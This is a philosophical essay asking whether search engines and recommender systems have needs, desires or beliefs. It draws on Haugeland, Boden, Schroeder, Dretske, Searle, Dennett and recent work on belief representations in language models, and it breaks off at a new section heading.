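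Quartz's *Should search algorithms be moral?* reports that a search about what happened to the dinosaurs brought up a creationist page whose headline differed from the query by one word. Asking where the dinosaurs went brought up a children's song about an asteroid. The article concludes that Google's search engine and most of its rivals are indifferent to truth, but the same example suggests that they were far from indifferent to whether a page matched the query. A librarian who always fetched the book with the closest title would be bad at the job, but she would still be trying to fetch something.

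Finally, the remark could mean that nothing can go well or badly for a search engine. This claim about its interests is partly independent of the others, since many people would say that a drought is bad for grass even though grass has no preferences.

Taken literally, the remark is only about queries, and the librarian could agree with it. The claim that nothing at all matters to a search engine needs a further argument, and philosophers have offered several.

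### Computers that don't give a damn

John Haugeland argued in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that computers don't understand language because they don't give a damn. In one of his examples, someone leaves a raincoat in the bathtub because it is still wet. The reader knows that "it" means the raincoat, since a wet bathtub would be no reason to put a coat there. In another, some boys put away their guns and run to the car. The guns are toys if their father has just driven up, and real if the police have. To follow sentences like these, a reader has to know what people are trying to do. Other stories involve shame or folly, and Haugeland held that only a being that cares about who it is, over its whole life, can follow those.

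*The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, presents Haugeland's points as unsolved problems in getting a machine to speak English. Most of those problems have since been solved. Language models routinely handle the raincoat example, and they can explain why a character in a story ought to be embarrassed. Someone who agrees with Haugeland can reply that the models only appear to understand. That may be right, but then computers' failure to handle such sentences was never good evidence that they don't care, since they have largely stopped failing and Haugeland's supporters still draw the same conclusion.

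The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a later version of the argument that depends less on what machines get wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence and human judgment* (Malik, 2020), Smith argues that people can represent the world, understand that a representation differs from the thing it represents, and have an ethical commitment to the thing itself. On this view, what matters morally about you is that you exist, not how somebody else pictures you. Smith concludes that a system with judgment must care about what it is thinking about, and that machines don't. Malik gives the example of a medical AI system that may sort patients by urgency and notice patterns that doctors miss, but has no commitment to the patients.

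This applies directly to ranking software. Suppose a visitor to Dallas wants a hotel in Paris, France, but opens a page about Paris, Texas, and falls asleep with it on his screen. The log records a long visit, so training treats the ranking as a success. The system cannot put the man's needs ahead of the log, because the log is its only information about him. But if the librarian heard that a reader had dozed off over the wrong book, she would know she had failed him, whatever her records showed.

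Smith's argument gives us good reason to say that a search engine does not care about the people who use it, which may be what most people would take Runciman's remark to mean. But it does not rule out that the engine wants recorded successes, just as a salesman who cares nothing for his customers can still badly want his commission.

### Needs

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence who died in 2025, began her 2018 essay *Robot says* with John Marcher, a Henry James character who believes that something sets him apart from everyone else. He finally learns that he is different because nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden writes that this makes him unlike other people but like AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

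Boden (2018) argues in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that computers have no real goals because they have no needs. On her account, people share certain needs, which are the basis of their caring. Individual goals vary, but people accept them only in relation to these needs.

An example in the essay makes the middle step clearer. Taylor (2018) quotes it at length, while arguing with it, in *Three rules for any article on AI*. A man is queuing outside a baker's to buy a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to serve sandwiches to someone grand, test the bread for ergot (a poisonous fungus), or paint it. In each case he wants the bread because of something else he cares about, and Boden thought that following these reasons far enough would lead to a need. If we ask why a search engine put the Texas page first, the reasons soon lead to what its engineers wanted, and the explanation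 is no longer about the engine itself.

Boden's arguments for this conclusion are not equally strong. Some are about feeling. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it felt no satisfaction, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". This establishes that the program has no feelings about the game, but a chess player who could no longer feel joy or disappointment might still be trying to win.

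She also argued that we can always explain a computer's goals by pointing to the goals of some human being. That is true of ranking software, but it doesn't show that the software has no goals of its own, because a goal can come from one being and belong to another. A sheepdog, for example, wants to herd, even though its urge can be explained by what shepherds wanted when they bred for it over many generations.

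Boden wrote that a program either works or it doesn't, and that needs belong only to systems that exist autonomously, by which she meant living organisms. Taylor asks what is so special about silicon, and points out that needing something is different from wanting it. *Meh bots* (2018), another reply to Boden, considers whether human motives might come from how things feel, such as the gnawing of hunger. If that feeling helps make people eat, it is an ordinary cause, and a machine could in principle have it. Otherwise, it can't be the source of the motive.

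Both replies concern what future machines might have, and neither shows that today's search engines need anything. *Meh bots* concedes that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation. Paul, a commenter on the post, proposed a test that does not depend on feelings or needs: a system cares about its goals if it can compare them all and weigh them against each other. The sphex wasp fails this test. It drags its prey to the nest and goes in to inspect, and each time an experimenter moves the prey a few inches in the meantime, it repeats the whole procedure while its young go unfed.

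A feed's ranking formula weighs likes against reports, but this doesn't show that either matters to the program. An engineer decided that one report should cancel fifty likes. The program only multiplies by those weights, and it can't reconsider them in a case the engineer did not foresee.

Many people still share Boden's view. In *Computers that want things*, a 2025 essay in the London Review of Books, James Meek writes that existing AI can't care. Someone who accepts this can still take the intentional stance. The post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be disastrous for humanity. According to the post, they grant that AI has no wants of its own but maintain that we can reason about it as though it did.

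### Why being alive might matter

Boden's restriction of needs to living things makes sense when we consider what a need is. A bacterium has to take in sugar and use it to rebuild itself, or it falls apart. Sugar matters to it in a straightforward sense, because its own activity keeps it in existence and that activity can fail.

In *Life as Self-Maintenance*, Wandschneider draws the line in the same place, describing an organism, unlike an automaton, as concerned with its own upkeep. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* adds a condition about history, because flames also organise themselves and nobody thinks they have goals. A flame can appear spontaneously, whereas an organism always comes from an earlier organism. Aeon's *Can computers think?* emphasises that something is always disturbing human beings, and that without something to put right there would be no goals and no care.

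A search engine's work does not keep it in existence in this way. If it returns useless pages all afternoon, its files stay the same. Bad results may eventually lead the company to replace it, but then the staff are protecting the service, and the old model does nothing to prevent its own removal. An idle server also feels no discomfort.

This is a good reason to say that ranking software has no needs of its own. It is a weaker reason to say that the software has no desires, because needs and desires don't always match. Grass needs water without wanting it, and a woman on hunger strike wants something so much that she lets her body fail. A defender of the argument can answer that only a living thing could have developed a desire like hers. But that is a claim about how desires have arisen so far, and it would take a further argument to show that they could not arise any other way.

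Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accept the connection between stakes and self-maintenance and propose building machines that have both. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that they suggest giving robots something like homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry within safe limits. They suspect that such a machine would discover basic goals for itself. Harvey (2024) argues that machines have no motivations of their own and "could not care less" because engineers have mostly built them as tools for people to use.

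We can imagine a recommender that fits the proposal. Suppose it had to pay for its own electricity out of advertising income, kept a reserve, and shut down for good if the money ran out. It would then need viewers' attention roughly as a bacterium needs sugar. The recommenders described so far are nothing like this, but the example suggests that the argument doesn't depend on being made of living cells.

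### Whether a machine can do well or badly

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, John Basl (2014) asks whether machines have interests. He distinguishes psychological interests, which require mental capacities, from "teleo interests", which depend on what a thing is for. On the best-known account of natural functions, a plant's roots are for taking up water because taking up water helped earlier plants with such roots survive. If having a function is enough for having an interest, water is good for the plant even though the plant has no mind.

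Basl argues that we should treat current machines as having no psychological interests. It is harder to deny that they have teleo interests, which come from having a function. Ranking software has a function because its designers built it for a purpose and kept the versions that worked in trials. Spam might therefore harm the search engine itself and not only Google, even though the function serves Google's purposes. Farmers bred wheat for their own purposes too, and anyone who thinks that rain is good for wild grasses will presumably think that it is good for wheat.

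This view has strange consequences. It implies that the hidden text porn sites used in the 1990s was bad for the search engines, because it stopped them from working properly. If a company keeps whichever version of its feed most improves its business measures, then improving those measures is at least part of what the feed is for. An even stranger consequence is that a rise in watching time might then be good for the feed even in a week when it made the viewers miserable. The feed would have an interest in my watching, but only in the sense in which a knife has an interest in staying sharp.

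Basl concludes that even if current machines have teleo interests, people need not consider them when deciding what to do. On his view, an engineer does not wrong an old ranking model by retiring it.

Other philosophers would stop the argument sooner, by denying that anything can be good or bad for a being that could never feel. Runciman seems to lean this way about companies. In the excerpt that The Economist printed, he says that people create and wind up companies very quickly, and that this doesn't matter because companies have no souls or feelings. This view implies that drought is bad for grass only in the way that rust is bad for a car, which some people will happily accept. The choice makes little practical difference for ranking software, because either nothing can go well or badly for a search engine, or something can but nobody has reason to mind.

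### Desire as learning from reward

The claim that ranking software has no preferences is easier to challenge because, according to one theory, desire depends on a kind of learning that some recommenders use.

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), starts from the observation that people typically act to get what they want, usually enjoy getting it, and learn to repeat whatever led to it. He treats the link with learning as the essential one, whereas many philosophers choose the link with action. Suppose a child finds a biscuit behind a tin. The taste sets off a signal in her brain that makes her more likely to repeat what she just did, and from then on she looks behind tins. On Schroeder's theory, she desires biscuits for their own sake if representing that she has got one tends to produce this kind of signal. He argues that in people, dopamine carries the signal.

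Desire normally leads to action and pleasure, but the theory doesn't define it by them. The theory can therefore explain how someone can want her grandparents to have been happy, even though she can't do anything about it. The definition doesn't require being alive or having needs, so a machine with the right kind of learning might satisfy it.

Whether a recommender does depends on how it learns, and the training formulas are less helpful here than one would expect. If the YouTube retrieval model that He and colleagues describe turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, a click changes the clicked video's score in proportion to

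r × (1 − P),

where r is the reward for the click and P is the probability that the model had given to that video. With a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8. The REINFORCE system that Chen and colleagues built, before their corrections, would push the score of a recommended video by R × (1 − P). For the same reward and probability, that is also 0.8.

A click predictor and a reinforcement learner differ in where their training examples come from. A click predictor can learn just as well from a video that a friend sent to the user as from one that it picked itself, because training corrects its predictions of what people do. A reinforcement learner learns from recommendations that it or an earlier version of the system made, and the reward measures what happened afterwards. Only the reinforcement learner resembles the child behind the tin, whose own action led to the biscuit.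 So on Schroeder's theory, a recommender that only predicts the next response has no desire for clicks. The Netflix system that Li and colleagues describe seems to be a recommender of this kind. The YouTube retrieval model is too, but it is closer to a reinforcement learner because its engineers chose the rewards with later results in mind.

A bandit algorithm does learn from its own choices. The still image with 4 successes in 10 showings, for example, had an estimated success rate of 0.417. One more success would raise the estimate to 0.462 and one more failure would lower it to 0.385. In both cases the change is the difference between the outcome and the estimate, divided by 13:

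(1 − 0.417)/13 = 0.045 and (0 − 0.417)/13 = −0.032.

Dopamine cells similarly fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. So a bandit has something very like the signal the theory requires, and we could say it desires successes.

There are two reasons to hesitate. First, the bandit might only be improving its estimates, while a fixed rule, to show whichever image gets the highest draw, plays the role of a desire. Second, the program is tiny and keeps only a few counts for each image. Schroeder's theory requires the system to represent what it wants, and a counter that goes up when somebody opens a video is about as simple as a representation can be. People who find it absurd to say that the counter wants anything face the same problem Dennett faced with the thermostat. They can accept that it has a very minor desire, or say how much richer the representation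 has to be.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning over a whole session have the strongest claim that something matters to them. The REINFORCE recommender returns to choices that were followed by good sessions, much as the child goes back to the tin. The music recommender that Matveev and colleagues built has a similar claim. If they are right about how Kuaishou's OneRec is trained, its claim is weaker, because it mainly learns to get high scores from another model.

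Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) supports a similar ordering. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. A program that labels photographs has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's outputs change the situation it faces afterwards, as the loud video in the earlier example did by driving viewers away. The reinforcement learner also learns which outputs lead to more reward over the whole sequence.

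A bandit algorithm is a borderline case on this account. Its choices determine what it learns, since it gets no data about an image it doesn't show, but showing one image doesn't change the circumstances of the next choice. A model that only predicts the next click does not qualify. Its recommendations affect what users watch later, but its training doesn't take those effects into account.

*Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* reports that Runciman wants people to keep machines that give answers separate from machines that make decisions, but objects that the line between the two is blurry. Recommenders support this objection, since two services might send a viewer the same list of videos, one as a prediction of what she will click and the other as a step towards a longer session.

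Butlin also argues that reinforcement learners can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons if they use a model of their surroundings to compare possible futures before they choose. None of the recommenders described so far looks ahead in this way, so the argument supports attributing at most minimal agency to them. Minimal agency does not imply feelings or any concern for the viewer.

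### When the reward is no longer there

In a system like the one Chen and colleagues built, learning and recommending happen at different times. Training uses logs of past use. As a viewer uses the app, the program updates its record of what she has watched, but the numbers that turn this record into recommendations stay fixed until the next round of training. The copy choosing her videos receives no reward for anything she does.

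On Schroeder's theory, that copy has no desires. Past rewards shaped its tendencies, but nothing in it now treats watching as a reward. It is like a man who has moved house but still drives to his old address after work out of habit. Many pleasant evenings there built the habit, but he doesn't want to go there now.

The fixed copy has no capacity to learn from rewards. This distinguishes it from a sleeping person, who keeps their desires while not learning from rewards in the usual way, but who still has the capacity to learn from them and will use it in the morning.

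A harder objection to answer is that a desire may outlast the learning that produced it. Suppose an illness destroys a woman's ability to learn from rewards but leaves everything else as it was. An hour later she is thirsty, finds the tap broken, and goes to look for a bottle. Almost everyone would say that she wants water. If they are right, the missing training signal does not prove that the fixed copy has no desires. But the woman's case is convincing because she looked for another way to get a drink when the first one failed, and showing that a recommender does anything comparable would take evidence about its behavior.

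Someone who wants to keep Schroeder's theory can attribute the desire to a larger system that includes the model, the logs and the programs that retrain it. That system does receive rewards and change in response. "The feed wants me to keep watching" could then be true of the service over several months but false of the program choosing videos tonight. The bandit, the simplest of these learners, doesn't need this larger system because it keeps learning while it works, updating its counts as viewers respond.

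The YouTube ranking model that Wang and colleagues describe differs in that its estimates of long-term value represent future reward even between rounds of training, and the system uses them to decide what to show. If direction of fit were the only test, such an estimate combined with a rule for choosing the highest one might count as a desire. But the estimate itself, like the probabilities in the ranking formula, looks more like a belief. Any desire would be in the rule, and it could be a desire for more watching only if the numbers the rule compares are about watching.

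## Whether a ranker's internal states are beliefs

In the earlier example of ranking two videos, the model estimated a 0.30 chance that the user, Ana, would finish video B. The number stays in a computer's memory for a fraction of a second, the ranking formula multiplies it by 2, and video B goes to the top of her feed. The number can be wrong about Ana, as a belief can, but a bathroom scale can also be wrong about someone's weight, and few people think a scale has beliefs. So the 0.30 might be a belief the feed has about Ana, or it might be a number that means something only to the engineers who read it.

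Chen and colleagues' program would have worked the same way if they had called its "belief" about the user a summary, so the engineers' vocabulary doesn't settle whether a ranker's internal states are beliefs.

### Searle's objection

John Searle thought McCarthy's thermostat example refuted the theory McCarthy used it to illustrate. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs in the same sense as people is no longer about the mind. McCarthy's supporters can answer that Searle has assumed what he needed to show. But Searle also had an explanation of what the thermostat lacks, which depends on where meaning comes from.

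Suppose a woman looks out of the window and thinks that it is raining. On Searle's view, her thought has original meaning, because it is about the rain whether or not anyone else interprets it. The cloud icon on her phone also means rain, but its meaning is derived from the people who designed it and read it that way. If she then says that the water in the gutter is looking for the drain, she is talking as if the water had a purpose. This as-if meaning is a convenient way of speaking and not a real kind of meaning.

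On this account, a search engine's index has derived meaning. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, explains the idea with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device people made for their own use. If someone put its text into a computer that answered typed questions, naive users might feel they were talking to somebody, but they would still be using a tool. The 0.30 also seems to have derived meaning, since engineers built that output to stand for a chance of finishing.

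Ana's user vector is harder to classify. Nobody chose what its numbers would stand for, and nobody reads them, so it isn't much like a road sign. Searle could say that it has only as-if meaning, or that it gets its meaning from the service as a whole, as a cog inside a clock has something to do with the time even though nobody looks at it. Either way, he would not credit the feed with a belief, and more data or better estimates would not change that, because he held that only something capable of consciousness can have original meaning.

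If he was right, saying "The feed thinks I'll like this" is like saying that an old map thinks a bridge is still there. The map is out of date and can mislead people who rely on it, but only a person can believe that the bridge is still there.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's answer begins with a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A coin with the right weight, size and material puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, and people say the machine has made a mistake. But nothing in the mechanism shows that it is a quarter detector with occasional errors rather than a flawless detector of quarters and slugs. Accepting the slug counts as a mistake because the machine's owners want quarters.

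Suppose someone then ships the vending machine to Panama. According to a coin dealer Dennett consulted, vending machines could not tell the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. A balboa puts the machine into the same physical state as a quarter does. But if a Panamanian drinks company chose the machine to collect balboas, it now makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter, not when it accepts a balboa. If the machine got there by accident, Dennett thought, the state produced by the first balboa would mean nothing, but its later states would mean something once somebody had put the machine to use.

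Searle could accept all this as a clear case of derived meaning, but Dennett wanted to show that people are in the same position as the machine. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it makes plans its builder never thought of. If no artefact can have original meaning, this robot has none. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes, and on that description people came about in much the same way as the robot. Dennett concluded that human thoughts also have derived meaning, which comes from what natural selection shaped brains to do.

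Searle's supporters can reply that this stretches the word "derived". A road sign has meaning only because people interpret it. Natural selection involves no reader or intention, so whatever meaning it produces doesn't depend on interpretation. Dennett saw the difficulty, and asked how real meaning could come from genes, whose own purposes are only as-if. He answered that selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without anything representing that reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. The objection has some force, but it doesn't clearly count against recommenders, because training also shapes vectors that nobody reads.

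Ana's feed contains something much like the coin machine. Suppose that in 1,000 cases like hers, the video plays to the end 300 times, but in 60 of those the viewer has fallen asleep. The program's estimate of 0.30 is then exactly right as the probability that the video will play to the end, but too high as the probability that somebody will watch it to the end, which is 0.24. A team deciding how much video to load in advance would use the estimate in the first way, and a team that wants to show people videos they enjoy would use it in the second. The same program would therefore be mistaken only when the second team uses it.

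Searle and Dennett could agree on every fact about this example, including that the number gets its meaning from a job people gave it. Searle would conclude that the feed therefore has no beliefs. Dennett would reply that this can't be the reason, because human beliefs also get their meaning from a job that something else gave them. The remaining dispute is about people, so learning more about the feed would not resolve it.

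### What learning adds

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential, but he thought a machine might acquire it by learning. His theory starts with the way one thing can indicate another. A doorbell's ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit sets it off, the ring doesn't indicate this, although it is still supposed to. A signal can therefore be wrong only if it has a function, and the doorbell's function comes from the people who installed it. Dretske wanted an account of functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. On his theory, an internal state that indicates something becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

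When a puppy first hears its lead rattle, a brain state occurs with the sound but has no particular effect. After a few weeks of walks, the same state makes the puppy run to the door. The state acquired this role because it indicated the lead, which was a good sign of a walk. If a bunch of keys then makes the same noise, the puppy runs to the door by mistake, and this counts as a mistake without anyone having to decide that it does.

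A hand-written rule fails Dretske's test for belief, however well it works. Suppose an engineer programs a feed to show more baking videos to anyone who has finished three. The program's counter indicates how many the user has finished, and it controls what she sees next. But the engineer made that connection, so the counter gets its function in the same way the doorbell does.

PageRank fails too. Its repeated rounds of calculation only find the numbers that satisfy a fixed formula, although they look a little like learning. An unsuccessful search never changes how the score affects the results. PageRank may pass when it is one signal among many in a trained model. If training increases the score's influence because searchers tend to stay on well-linked pages, then learning has given the score some control over the results because of what it indicates.

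A trained recommender does better on Dretske's test. Some pattern in Ana's vector goes with a taste for baking, and training gave that pattern its influence over the 0.30 estimate because it helped to predict what people did. But an engineer wrote the formula that multiplies the estimate by 2 and adds it to the score, so the estimate's influence on the feed was not learned. In the REINFORCE recommender that Chen and colleagues built, training shaped the whole route from the user's state to the choice of video to propose. A vector that nobody can read therefore meets the test most clearly, while the labelled estimate meets it at most partly.

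A function produced by training can belong to the ranker even though engineers choose what the training rewards. A guide dog's trainer also chooses which behaviour to reward, but the dog still learns to recognise kerbs. Dretske told Dennett that the robot with the capsule could probably acquire original meaning during its first days or years of service, although it could have none when its builder first switched it on.

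Jerry Fodor, another philosopher who believed in original meaning, pointed out that the theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong. Animals have no such line. Many recommenders have something close to one, at the end of each round of training. Fodor's objection is stronger against the bandit that chooses still images for videos, because it never stops learning.

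Dretske's theory also implies that no belief is innate. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything about rivals, and Dretske accepted that it has no beliefs about them. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state its meaning within one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

Teleosemantic theories allow this. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and usually that its function depends on what natural selection favoured it for. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving objects and that helped earlier toads to catch flies. They argue that training does for a language model what selection did for the toad, since it keeps the settings that reduce error. They see no reason why it should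 matter that mutations are random while training moves each setting in the direction that lowers the error. Their argument applies equally well to a recommender.

It is less clear what the recommender's states would then be about. If training kept a pattern in Ana's vector because it predicted recorded finishes, perhaps the pattern is only about recorded finishes, and the feed is right about the people who fell asleep. Dennett preferred more generous readings and defended them with an example from Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, including fish, have nerve cells that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. Before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things with that symmetry were other animals seen from the front. So it makes sense to say that the cells signal that something is looking at the fish, even though they detect only symmetry.

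Someone could argue in the same way that a state which tracks recorded finishes has the function of tracking enjoyment, because recorded finishes usually come from people who enjoyed the video. But a fish that flees from every symmetrical shadow wastes energy and misses meals, whereas training that uses only playback records does not penalize a model for counting a sleeping viewer as a happy one. The argument is more plausible for a service that also surveys its viewers and discards models that do badly in the surveys.

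### Four standards for a belief

Philosophers have usually inferred people's beliefs from what they say and do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this works badly for language models. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, a researcher can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and change any number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to generate text. How much such a state resembles a belief depends on how well it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

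Researchers can apply the same test to ranking software. With language models, they train a separate program, called a probe, to read a model's confidence in a claim from its internal numbers. For the 0.30, that part of the work is already done, because the feed's engineers built an output that gives the ranker's confidence directly.

Accuracy means being right, or nearly right, about the things the system is supposed to track. An estimate such as 0.30 can be calibrated, though it can't be simply true or false of Ana, who will either finish the video or not. If the feed gives 1,000 people a 0.30 chance of finishing a video, about 300 of them should finish it. If only 210 do, the feed's estimates are too high.

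A calibrated model's estimates can still give little information about individual people. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people are keen bakers, half of whom finish the video, and that only a tenth of the other 500 do. One model gives everyone an estimate of 0.30, and another gives the bakers 0.50 and the rest 0.10. The Brier score, a standard way to score such models, penalizes an estimate x by (1 − x)² if the person finishes and x² if she doesn't.

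| | Keen bakers | Everyone else | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who finish | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Model that ignores baking | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model that notices baking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the lower penalty because it distinguishes people who really differ. The Brier score is also "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the chance she believes. If she thinks the chance is 0.30 and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she says 0.50 instead, it rises to 0.25.

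Herrmann and Levinstein mention that rewards based on such scores can get honest forecasts out of people, but that language models have no reason to respond to them. Training a ranking model with a strictly proper penalty, however, pushes its estimates towards the real frequencies whether or not the model cares about the score.

Engineers can also push the estimates away from the real frequencies. Suppose they want people to finish more videos, so they count each finish twice in training. For a group in which 30 per cent finish, the estimate that minimises the usual logarithmic penalty is now 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70), or about 0.46. That number is too high as a prediction, and more training of the same kind will not correct it, because it partly reflects what the engineers want. It no longer has the direction of fit of a belief, but it is not a desire either. A model with estimates like this might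 rank videos very well while failing the standard of accuracy.

Even an accurate state may track the wrong thing. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the test sentences contained "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Similarly, a feed's estimates might look good because people finish short videos more often than long ones. A test on videos of equal length would show whether the model has learned anything else about Ana.

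The 0.30 does worst on coherence. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a belief-like state should roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a claim, and extend to combinations of claims. If a model has degrees of belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also have a degree of belief in both being true. The ranking model cannot combine its estimates this way. It estimates how likely Ana is to finish video B and how likely she is to like it, but not how likely she is to finish it and then dislike it, or how likely she would be to finish it if her sister sent it to her.

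The estimates it does have can conflict. Suppose separate parts of the model predict a 0.30 chance that Ana will finish the video and a 0.25 chance that she will get past the halfway point. She can't finish without passing the halfway point, so the first estimate shouldn't be higher than the second, but training that corrects each estimate separately doesn't enforce this. The model might also give a different estimate, 0.18, to a second copy of video B uploaded under a new title. If a person gave two answers about one film because its title had changed, her friends would wonder what she really thought. People are incoherent too, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. But most ranking models can represent so few claims that there is little room for coherence of any kind.

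Uniformity requires the same internal state, read in the same way, to mark truths in every domain. A language model that marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another would fail. The feed can easily pass in one respect, because a single output estimates the chance that a user will finish a video, whether it is about cooking, football or the news. But all of these estimates are about whether someone will finish a video. The feed can make them for millions of videos without ever representing whether the recipe in video B works.

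The 0.30 estimate best meets the standard of use, which requires a belief to guide what the system does. If an engineer lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.19, video B's score drops from 0.60 to 0.38, and video A, which scores 0.40, takes its place. An identical estimate that the service calculated for a monthly report but left out of the ranking formula would fail this standard.

Looking at how a state is used also helps with services that show people the interests they have inferred. Ana's feed might show her a list of topics it thinks she likes and let her delete the wrong ones. The list looks like a set of beliefs she can correct. If deleting "true crime" stops the murder documentaries, she has changed a state that was guiding her feed. But if a separate program wrote the list by summarising her history, and the ranking model never reads it, deleting the entry changes only the list.

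### When the search engine answers in sentences

Most of these states concern users and what they will click. A search engine could also have states about the rest of the world. Suppose it collects a museum's opening time from fifty websites, weights each site by how often that site has agreed with the others on other facts, and assigns a 90 per cent probability to ten o'clock. That number could be wrong about the museum even if every user was satisfied with the search results. It is a better candidate for a belief about the museum than anything in the feed.

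Search engines that write their answers with a language model raise the question more directly, because they produce claims such as "The museum opens at nine". Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have the internal states that belief would require. They take conditions from several theories of representation: the states should carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They argue there is good evidence that language models' internal states meet each condition.

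One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is an experiment by Kenneth Li and others with the board game Othello. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could then read from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A clever enough probe might have worked out the position from a record of the moves, so the researchers also tested whether the model used this information. They changed the numbers that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. However, Goldstein and Levinstein also report a finding that the model may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

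Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. On most theories, believing something also involves being disposed to act on it to get what one wants, and a model's behaviour can change a great deal when someone rewords a request. They consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Programs that use language models to write and repair software over many steps offer better evidence of stable aims, but users set those aims, and the programs may start every session with no memory of the last.

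Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, reaches a more definite answer by using a less demanding standard, Dennett's test of successful prediction. When he tried it on ChatGPT, the program answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he had not been in Rome on his wedding day, and that Sally, an imaginary fan who wanted to see where her favourite author was married, should go to Berdychiv. A single belief about Balzac predicts all three answers, while a database would only have returned the record. In another trial, ChatGPT answered that he had married in Paris. Frankish concludes that language models have millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, to keep making suitable moves in a conversation.

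Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, also thinks belief is a good candidate for something humans and language models might share. He calls a mental concept deep if it depends on how a state works inside, and shallow if it depends mainly on what the state leads its owner to do. Nausea is deep because it involves particular processes in the body. Belief is shallower, since people say a friend believes eating meat is wrong because of how she shops, cooks and votes, without knowing anything about her neurons. Shevlin suggests treating belief as varying along several dimensions, such as how readily a state changes with evidence and how widely its owner can draw conclusions from it. He sets aside whether a model's states have real content, so his argument does not answer Searle.

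Not all of these arguments apply to the component that ranks. Goldstein and Levinstein rely partly on features that any trained network might have. Ana's vector carries information about her, affects what she sees and results from training, so it meets three of their conditions. Researchers would have to examine the model itself to find out whether the vector mirrors the structure of anything or supports reasoning, since the Othello results can't show this. Goldstein and Levinstein add that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but they argue that language models meet them to a much higher degree. An ordinary click predictor probably falls somewhere in between.

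Shevlin's argument excludes most ranking models. He expects the "beliefs" of a chess computer to have too little in common with human beliefs to be worth grouping with them, because they concern only the game and lead to no conclusions beyond it. A state that predicts whether Ana will finish a video has the same limits. Frankish is more open to calling such states beliefs. He notes that some chatbots collect information about each user to adjust their replies, and he allows that this might justify crediting them with beliefs about individual people. If so, a recommender that adjusts to its users seems to qualify too.

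The boundary is less clear for rankers built from language models, such as the YouTube retrieval system of He and colleagues and the Netflix system of Li and colleagues. Such a model might keep an internal state about what bread is and use it to predict who will watch a video on sourdough. Or training on viewing records might overwrite that state. Probes could help settle this if researchers also changed the states they found and checked whether the recommendations changed.

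In a search engine that answers in sentences, one model often ranks the pages and another writes the answer. Suppose the ranking model puts an old web page about the museum at the top, and the language model answers from it that the museum opens at nine. If someone edits the page to say ten, the answer changes to ten. The language model's state about the museum may therefore last only as long as the conversation, but during that time it can support further answers, such as that a visitor who arrives at half past nine will get in. If anything in the system believes that the museum opens at nine, it is the language model. The ranking model estimated only that the page would suit the query, and that estimate could be right even if the museum was still closed at nine.

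## Tests of whether a recommender pursues a goal

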